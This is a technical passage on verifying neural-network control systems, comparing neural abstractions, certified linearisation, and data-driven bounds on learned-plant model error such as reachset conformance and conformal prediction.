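An older way to build a hybrid automaton is to cut the region into equal triangles and interpolate the vector field linearly on each one. For the jet engine, eight triangles give an error bound of 1.33, while networks with nine modes on average had a mean bound of 0.11. This comparison is biased towards the networks, because the bound for the triangles comes from a general formula that uses the strongest curvature everywhere, whereas dReal checked the networks' actual error. The triangle method also always produces a result, whereas on the exponential model only half the training runs for networks with ten neurons reached the required error of 0.5 within five minutes.

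### Constant, linear and curved abstractions

*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* compares three activation functions, each of which produces a different kind of abstraction. Step functions, which jump from 0 to 1, give a constant rate of change in each mode. ReLU neurons give a linear equation in each mode, and sigmoid neurons give a single smooth nonlinear equation. Step functions have zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent does not work, and the experiments used a slower, gradient-free search method.

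These are the averages for the model called Non-Lipschitz 2 above, with a time horizon of one second. The total includes training and proof:

| Rate of change | Tool | Error bound | Modes | Reachable set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant per mode | PHAVer | 1.97 | 73 | 16.0 s | 33.0 s |
| Linear per mode | SpaceEx | 0.12 | 24 | 4.4 s | 86.5 s |
| Smooth, nonlinear | Flow\* | 0.08 | 1 | 265.8 s | 368.4 s |

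The simplest equations, those with a constant rate, gave the fastest reachability computation on only two of the five models tested with all three options. A constant rate is a poor approximation, so the disturbance has to be large, and the reachable set then spreads over many modes. On a model with four states, SpaceEx took 0.13 seconds for the linear version and PHAVer took 15.8 seconds for the constant one. The smooth abstraction is useful because Flow\* can handle it even when the original equation has infinite derivatives.

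A single error bound for the whole region is also looser than necessary, since the network may fit some modes much better than others. Once the modes are known, the solver can prove a separate bound for each. On Non-Lipschitz 2 with linear modes, this reduced the average bound from 0.14 to 0.07 and added about two seconds of solver time. SpaceEx then finished six of ten runs instead of three.

The largest model in these experiments had six states, but only one of its equations is nonlinear, so it is easier than its dimension suggests. Even so, the solver was again the bottleneck, taking 323 seconds on average and 27 minutes in one case to prove the error bound, while SpaceEx needed 0.26 seconds.

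### Certified linearisation

dReal is slow because it reasons about the plant's nonlinear functions and the network at the same time. Certified linearisation, a method from 2025, separates them. It divides X into boxes and replaces f in each box with its linear Taylor approximation plus an interval that provably contains the remainder. The comparison with a ReLU network then involves only piecewise linear functions, which a specialised network verifier can handle much faster.

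If the verifier proves the error bound for a box, that box is finished. Otherwise, the method checks whether the true error exceeds e at the state the verifier returned. If so, the state is a counterexample. If not, the linear approximation was too rough, and the method splits the box in two.

The two-neuron network for the tank is checked against a tolerance of 0.08 for levels between 0.25 and 2.25. With one linear approximation at the midpoint, the error bound is 0.168, although the true error never exceeds 0.0625. The proof succeeds after two cuts divide the range into intervals from 0.25 to 0.75, 0.75 to 1.25 and 1.25 to 2.25. The intervals are shorter at low levels because the square root curves more there.

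The method also treats each equation separately and cuts only along variables that make it nonlinear. In the jet engine model,

dx/dt = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1

dy/dt = 3x − y

the first equation is curved only in x, so there is no reason to cut along y. The second is already linear and needs no cuts at all.

The developers compared their method with dReal on the same networks. The times cover only the proof of the error bound:

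| Model | Hidden neurons | Certified linearisation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 10 + 16 | 4.35 s | 27.18 s |
| Jet engine | 3 × 64 | 19.27 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 12 | 0.18 s | 39.37 s |
| Steam governor | 3 × 64 | 69.47 s | over 1 hour |
| Water tank | 3 × 64 | 0.56 s | 458.91 s |
| Spacecraft | 3 × 64 | 94.51 s | over 1 hour |

Larger networks can have tighter bounds. For the jet engine, the tolerance was 0.012 with the large network and 0.039 with the small one. But 192 ReLU neurons can produce far more modes than SpaceEx can handle, so the bottleneck may move from the proof to the reachability computation, which the experiments did not include.

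Another test shows that a network with a small average error can still have large errors in places. The network predicted 50 future states of a two-variable system whose exact solution is known. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The method still found 29 violations of a tolerance of 0.1, all from two starting states, both near a corner of the region, where training data are often sparse. It proved that the error stays within this tolerance for 99.03% of the region. dReal would have returned a single counterexample and no information about where the network is reliable.

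A partial result like this can still support a safety proof. For a learned vector field, the tool would have to verify that the reachable tube avoids the uncertified part of the region.

### Plants with control inputs

The six models that Abate and colleagues tested have no control inputs. For a plant dx/dt = f(x, u), the error bound has to hold for every combination of state and command:

|f(x, u) − g(x, u)| ≤ e for every x in X and every u in U

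where U is a set that contains every command the controller can give. The proof then works as before. At each sample time, the real trajectory gives the controller certain measurements, and the controller answers with a command. If the abstraction is in the same state, its controller receives the same measurements and gives the same command. The two vector fields differ by at most e until the next sample, so the abstraction can follow the real trajectory through every control period.

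The error bound does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands. If engineers retrain the controller, they have to repeat the reachability computation but not the proof of the bound, as long as the new commands stay in U and the states stay in X.

However, the solver has to search over the control inputs as well as the states. The spacecraft in the table above has five states and two control inputs, the thrust and its direction, so its network takes seven inputs. In a hybrid automaton, changes in the control inputs can also switch neurons on or off.

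Many plants have the simpler form dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u, in which the command enters linearly. Jha and George (2026), in *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, train one network for f and another for G. If their errors are at most e_f and e_G, and commands never exceed M in size, the total error is at most

e_f + e_G · M

Both errors depend only on the state, so a solver could bound them without searching over commands. Large commands are a problem because the formula multiplies one of these errors by the command. In the cruise control equation, the command u enters as 2u. If the network has learned a factor of 1.95 instead of 2, a command of 3 causes an error of 0.15 in the rate of change of acceleration.

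Jha and George prove that suitable networks exist for any desired accuracy. Under additional smoothness conditions, halving the error takes about four times as many neurons. Any particular trained network would still need its own proof of accuracy.

Products of states and commands can make bounds on linearisation error unnecessarily loose. For example, if the state x and command u both lie between −1 and 1, the linear approximation of ux² at the centre is zero, so the true error lies between −1 and 1. Ordinary interval bounds on the second derivatives give −3 to 3. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, tighten such bounds by moving from the centre to the final point one variable at a time. Each second derivative then has to be bounded only over the ranges of the variables moved so far, with the others fixed at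 the centre. In this example, moving x first gives bounds of −2 and 2, while moving u first gives the exact bounds.

Fang and colleagues also handle neural network plants. Their reachable tubes allow for disturbances, so a proven bound on the model error could be treated as one more disturbance. They report results for systems with up to 168 states. However, their models are discrete-time, and they design a controller around one planned trajectory instead of verifying an existing neural network controller.

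When the equations are known, the analysis can also skip the network model of the plant. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) encloses each nonlinear function of the plant between piecewise linear upper and lower bounds, which tools for ReLU networks can process together with the controller. Like the method of Fang and colleagues, OVERT works in discrete time, but it handles neural network controllers directly and needs no training. It is therefore a natural first choice when a discrete-time model is good enough.

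### A learned plant as the known equation

A trained neural ODE counts as a known equation because anyone with its weights can calculate its vector field at any state. Engineers can use these methods to replace a complicated learned plant with a simpler one. The 2023 experiments included a two-dimensional neural ODE with three hidden layers of tanh neurons. Flow\* took 205 seconds to compute the reachable set directly. With a ReLU abstraction of only five neurons, the whole procedure took 18 seconds on average, but the abstraction added a disturbance of up to 0.2. The comparison did not include NNV or other tools designed for neural ODEs.

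Certified linearisation has handled a much larger case, in which a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons was trained to model the three-dimensional Lorenz system. A second network, trained to imitate the first, has five layers of 128 neurons and 98.4% fewer parameters. The proof that the two networks never differ by more than 0.6 took 89 hours and used about 3.5 million boxes. Because the large network also uses ReLU neurons, the method had to replace its Taylor approximation with linear upper and lower bounds.

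Both proofs compare one model with another. The solver provides only e₂, a bound on the error between the simple network and the large one. If the large network is within e₁ of the real plant, then the simple network is within e₁ + e₂ of the plant.

The solver can help bound e₁ if engineers know the form of the real equation and have proven ranges for its constants. For example, a 50% uncertainty in the cruise control car's drag coefficient adds an error of at most 0.045 at speeds up to 30 metres per second. If a network is within 0.01 of the equation that uses the middle value of the coefficient, a disturbance of up to 0.055 covers every car whose coefficient is in the range. The solver can also treat the coefficient as another unknown and search for the worst combination of speed and drag coefficient.

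This approach cannot be used for a plant known only from recordings. The solver can rule out a large error at an unrecorded state only if it has a formula for the real vector field, or at least proven limits on the field's value there.

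## Error bounds when only data are available

Without equations for the real plant, a bound on the model error has to rest on recorded data and an assumption about unrecorded situations. The error on held-out validation data is not such a bound, partly because it is usually an average. A root-mean-square error of 0.02 over 10,000 validation points is compatible with an error of 2 at one point and none at the others. Using the largest validation error solves that problem but still covers only the recorded points.

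Suppose the real plant follows dx/dt = −x + 0.2 sin(20x), and every recorded state is a multiple of π/20 (about 0.157). The sine is zero at all these points, so the model dx/dt = −x fits the training and validation data perfectly. Halfway between adjacent multiples, the model's error in dx/dt is 0.2. The example is contrived, but the data alone cannot rule out such an error.

### Distance to the nearest recording

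One way to exclude such cases is to assume a limit on how fast the plant's vector field can change from one state to the next. Write z for a state together with a command, and let zᵢ be the nearest recording, at distance r. Between zᵢ and z, the real vector field f changes by at most L_f · r and the learned one, g, by at most L_g · r, where L_f and L_g are their Lipschitz constants. Therefore

|f(z) − g(z)| ≤ |f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)| + (L_f + L_g) · r

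If the error at the recording is 0.02, the two constants add up to 4, and the recording is 0.05 away, the bound is 0.02 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.22. The distance term contributes 0.20 of this, so halving the distance lowers the bound to 0.12, while halving the error at the recording lowers it only to 0.21.

To get one bound for a whole region, engineers use the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest recording. The reachability tool can then add the bound to the learned plant as a disturbance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that an established family of data-driven reachability methods needs both a Lipschitz constant and the covering radius for nonlinear systems.

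The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the dimension. For one variable between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced recordings leave no point more than 0.05 from the nearest one. A fully learned cruise control plant has eight inputs, so ten values per axis take 100 million recordings. The points farthest from these recordings are 0.05 away along each axis, which is a straight-line distance of 0.14 and raises the error bound from 0.22 to 0.59. Bringing the distance back to 0.05 takes 29 values per axis, or about 500 billion recordings, which is more than 300 years of driving at 50 recordings per second. The method is practical mainly when known equations leave only a small part of the plant unknown.

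The other difficulty is the constant L_f. A tool can compute L_g from the network's weights, but it can't compute L_f because the plant is unknown. The steepest slope between two recordings can underestimate L_f but never overestimate it. In the sine example, the slope between any two recordings has magnitude 1. Using this as L_f gives a bound of 0.157 halfway between recordings, which is less than the true error of 0.2. The true constant is 5, which gives a bound of 0.47.

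L_f therefore has to come from outside the data, for instance from the greatest stiffness a spring can have. Assuming a value for L_f limits the height of any bump hidden between recordings, and the theorem in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* shows that methods relying on data alone lack this assumption. When a robot hand touches an object, the forces can change so abruptly that no useful constant exists. The error bound also has to include measurement noise, since f(zᵢ) is a measured rate of change.

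### Enlarging the model until it covers the recordings

Engineers can also add a disturbance to the learned plant and enlarge that disturbance until the model's reachable sets contain every recorded trajectory. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every possible test and at every time step, its reachable set contains all outputs that the real system can produce. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) describe this property as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system. But engineers cannot run every possible test, so in practice they check only the recorded ones. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines the property in terms of a series of test cases.

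Suppose the learned plant is dx/dt = −x + d, where the disturbance d satisfies |d| ≤ e, and three recorded runs start at x = 1 and reach 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40 after one second. The model's reachable set at that time is 0.368 ± 0.632e, so the smallest e that covers all three runs is 0.051. If a fourth run ends at 0.42, e has to rise to 0.082.

For larger models, Lützow and Althoff turn the search into an optimisation problem:

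1. Simulate the model with the starting state and inputs of each recorded test, and linearise it along the resulting trajectory.
2. Describe the uncertainty in the starting state, the disturbance and the sensor readings by zonotopes whose generators have fixed directions but unknown lengths.
3. Require every measurement to lie in the model's reachable set at its time step.
4. Choose the lengths that satisfy this requirement and make the total width of the reachable sets as small as possible.

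Because of the linearisation, the requirement and the total width are both linear in the unknown lengths, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Solving it took 1.6 seconds for 40 time steps, with ten tests of a water tank model and three measured outputs. The later safety proof must use the same reachability method or a more cautious one, because a tighter method could exclude measurements that the fitted sets contained.

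Lützow and Althoff tried the method on EDGAR, an automated research vehicle. They fitted the uncertainty to 84 recordings of six time steps each, then checked it on 304 other recordings of ten steps. With known values for the wheelbase and two other constants of the car, the reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements. When the procedure also estimated these constants from the data, the sets contained 93.6%. Multiplying the fitted uncertainty by 1.2 raised these figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and with a factor of 3 the sets contained every measurement. But a factor of 3 is known to suffice only for these 304 recordings, and Lützow and Althoff make no mathematical claim about unseen data.

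The lower figure for the more flexible model indicates a risk for neural ODEs. A flexible model can follow the recordings closely, so a small disturbance is enough to cover them but may not cover new ones. A neural ODE has far more than three adjustable constants, so its disturbance should be fitted to recordings that were not used to train it.

Lützow and Althoff also studied models with no known equations. They generated formulas by genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, and they mention that neural networks could work similarly. Some formulas with small prediction errors had exploding reachable sets. When the search used only prediction errors, 29.6% of attempts failed, meaning that they produced either no conformant model or one whose reachable sets were more than 100 times too large. The failure rate was 0.12% when the search instead minimised the size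 of the conformant reachable sets in the last five of its 100 rounds.

The same criterion could improve the training of neural ODE plants. If the reachable sets must contain the recordings, a model that contracts faster than the real machine needs a larger disturbance. The larger disturbance enlarges the sets, so contracting too fast does less to reduce a penalty on large sets like the one Shen and Chou use.

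### What a conformant model can still miss

The fitted disturbance can be smaller than the model error, even along the recorded trajectories. In the example above, suppose the real vector field is higher than the model's by 0.2 for the first half-second and lower by 0.2 for the next. The two effects largely cancel, so after one second the real state is only 0.031 below the prediction, and a disturbance of 0.049 covers the difference. A new controller might keep the plant in states where the error always has the same sign, and the disturbance would then need to be about four times as large. More frequent measurements reduce this problem.

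Reachset conformance may also be too weak when the plant is under feedback control. It requires each measurement to lie in the model's reachable set at the time of that measurement, but it does not require a single model trajectory to pass through all of them. This does not matter for safety if the inputs are fixed in advance. In a control loop, however, each command depends on the current state, so if the model cannot pass through the same states as the real plant, its controller may never give the same commands.

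If sensors measure the full state, engineers can restart the model at every recorded state and require the disturbance to account for the model's mismatch with the data over each single step. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) applies the method of Lützow and Althoff to a cartpole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. It attributes all of the mismatch to a disturbance added at each step, which is easy to calculate as the difference between the measured and the predicted next state.

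### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses recordings held out from training to give an error bound that holds with a stated probability. For each of these calibration trajectories, engineers compute the largest prediction error at any time step. With 999 trajectories, they take the 950th smallest of these errors as the bound. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the 50 largest, so it stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95%.

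The argument requires no Lipschitz constant, no limit on the noise and no particular kind of model, so it also works for a neural ODE. However, each sample must be a whole trajectory. Neighbouring states in one recording tend to have similar errors, so 999 recordings of 50 steps are not 49,950 independent samples.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They have only one, and its errors may be unusually small. Huang and colleagues calculate that with 100 calibration trajectories, the true probability is below 95% in 43.6% of cases. With 999 trajectories, it is below 95% in about 48% of cases, though usually by less than one percentage point. To be 95% confident that the bound covers at least 95% of new trajectories, engineers with 999 calibration trajectories need to use the 961st smallest error as the bound instead of the 950th. This guarantee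 requires at least 59 trajectories, and with exactly 59 the bound is the largest error.

Raising the coverage takes many more trajectories than raising the confidence. With 405 trajectories, the largest observed error bounds the error on 95% of new trajectories, with a failure probability of one in a billion. At 95% confidence, covering 99.9% of new trajectories takes 2,995 trajectories, and covering all but one in a million takes about three million. Each trajectory is a run of the real machine, whereas GoTube's confidence level can be raised with extra simulations. That confidence level applies to the computed tube, not to the model error.

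A safety proof built on such a bound is also weaker than a worst-case proof. With 95% coverage, one run in 20 may leave the computed tube. Over 14 independent runs, the chance that at least one leaves it can be just over 50%. A run that leaves the tube may still be safe, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Reachset conformance can provide a similar guarantee if the tests are independent random draws. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary neural networks. The method places zonotopes of uncertainty inside the network, fits their sizes with a linear program and uses scenario theory to bound the probability that a new output falls outside the predicted set. The paper's networks perform general prediction and classification tasks, and none models the plant of a control loop.

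Scenario theory requires more data points as the number of fitted sizes grows. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, fitting one size takes 59 data points and fitting ten takes 311. The EDGAR car's fit used 84 recordings for 16 sizes. Even if those recordings were independent draws, the theory would guarantee only about 74% coverage of whole recordings of the same length. The car's results on new measurements were much better, but they do not guarantee higher coverage.

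### When the controller changes

A conformal bound holds only for new trajectories from the same distribution as the calibration data, and the controller helps determine that distribution. In the earlier braking example, recordings of gentle braking give a bound close to zero. When a new controller brakes hard, the real car stops about 19 metres beyond the model's prediction in every run, so the coverage falls from 95% to zero.

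One correction, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to recordings that resemble the new controller's behaviour. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs contain hard braking, all with larger errors than the other runs, and the new controller brakes hard in 50% of its runs. The ordinary 95% bound is the median error of the hard-braking runs. Half of the new controller's hard-braking runs exceed it, so the bound fails in 25% of all its runs instead of 5%. Weighted conformal prediction counts each hard-braking calibration run five times and each of the others about 0.56 times. This raises the bound to the error that one in ten hard-braking runs exceeds, so it again covers 95% of the new controller's runs.

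The weight of each recording is its probability under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one. The plant's behaviour cancels out because it is the same in both cases, so the weight depends only on the starting state and the commands. Weights can still become very large over many control periods. If the new controller is 1.2 times as likely to give each of 50 recorded commands, the weight of that recording is about 9,100, and a few such recordings can determine the whole bound.

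A neural network controller is a harder case because it normally gives exactly one command in each state. Old recordings almost never contain those commands, so almost all of them get zero weight. Weighting therefore suits a change in the starting states better than a new network.

Huang and colleagues reduce the dependence on the controller instead of correcting for it. Their method splits each state in the calibration data into the model's prediction for the recorded inputs and a remaining error, and calibrates only the error. For the prediction, it computes a reachable set that allows every input within given limits, so this part holds for any controller that respects the limits. A set drawn directly around the recorded states would depend more on the old controller, which steered the plant to those states.

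For a linear plant, the remaining error comes from noise and model error, and only the effect of the model error depends on the controller. Huang and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with five states and a nonlinear one with two. The computed sets contained more than 99% of trajectories on average after both the starting states and the controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

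They used a linear model fitted by least squares, with several local linear models for the nonlinear system. A neural ODE could replace these, but the main concern would then be the model error, which still depends on the controller. Allowing every input also discards the link between a state and its control command, which tools for neural network control systems are designed to preserve.

The most direct remedy is to record new calibration trajectories with the new controller. This restores the guarantee, but engineers have to run the unverified controller on the real machine and repeat the recordings whenever they retrain the network.

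### Learned plants in published systems

Three published systems combine learned dynamics with reachability analysis, and each treats the model error differently:

| Work | Learned plant | Controller | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhang | Neural ODE for one part of a power network | Conventional | Fitted to recordings |
| Tsujio and colleagues | Step map | Ordinary program code | Bound assumed |
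| Shen and Chou | Neural ODE for a pushing robot | Neural network | Not bounded |

In *Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids*, Zhou and Zhang (2021) studied four connected microgrids, small power networks with their own generators. They assumed that the equations of one microgrid were unknown and trained a neural ODE to replace them. They kept the physical equations for the other three. Currents and control signals link the neural ODE and the physical equations into one differential equation.

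Zhou and Zhang linearise this equation at each time step, much as CORA does, and add a box of possible model errors to the rate of change. For each recorded trajectory, a linear program finds a small error box for which rectangular boxes around the reachable sets contain the recording. The final error box covers the results for all recordings. This is reachset conformance applied to a neural ODE, and its guarantee likewise covers only the recorded trajectories. Because a recording may lie outside the reachable sets themselves, a later proof has to use sets at least as large as the rectangular boxes around them.

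The tests covered five simulated versions of the network, with different controllers and power sources and with each generator's output uncertain by 20%. In normal operation, the reachable sets from the partly learned plant closely enclosed those from the true equations. The neural ODE also reproduced short circuits and broken connections, although its training data contained only small fluctuations. It extrapolated better than the oscillator experiments of Göring and colleagues would suggest, perhaps because three of the four microgrids kept their true equations. However, these results come from a simulator, where the true equations are available for comparison.

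RampoNN, the system of Tsujio and colleagues, searches control programs for sequences of decisions that lead to physical damage. Its plant models are step maps of a water tank and a car engine, trained on simulations. At every step, RampoNN enlarges the reachable set by an assumed bound on the model's error. It discards the program branches that this analysis finds safe, then searches the rest for violations in the original system. If the assumed bound is too small, RampoNN may discard a branch that contains a real violation. Tsujio and colleagues report the accuracy of their networks as a mean squared error, which does not imply such a bound.

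Shen and Chou's tool comes closest to a complete neural network control system with a learned plant. In their pushing task, a robot moves a T-shaped object. A neural ODE with two hidden layers of 64 neurons models the motion, and a second network controls the robot. They trained both networks on data from a physics simulator.

To judge the computed sets, they took 1,000 random initial sets, ran 64 starting states from each through the true dynamics, and compared the volumes of the resulting sets with those of the computed ones. Similar volumes show that the computed sets are not far too large, but a set of the right size can still lie in the wrong place. Their plots, however, show real trajectories that closely match the computed sets. They also ran the planner on a real robot arm, where it updated its plan about ten times per second, but they did not measure how often the arm stayed within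 the computed sets.

Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and they suggest using conformal prediction to bound the model error. Their planner chooses new commands at every step, so the calibration runs would have to come from the planner itself, or the bound would need a correction for the change in behaviour.
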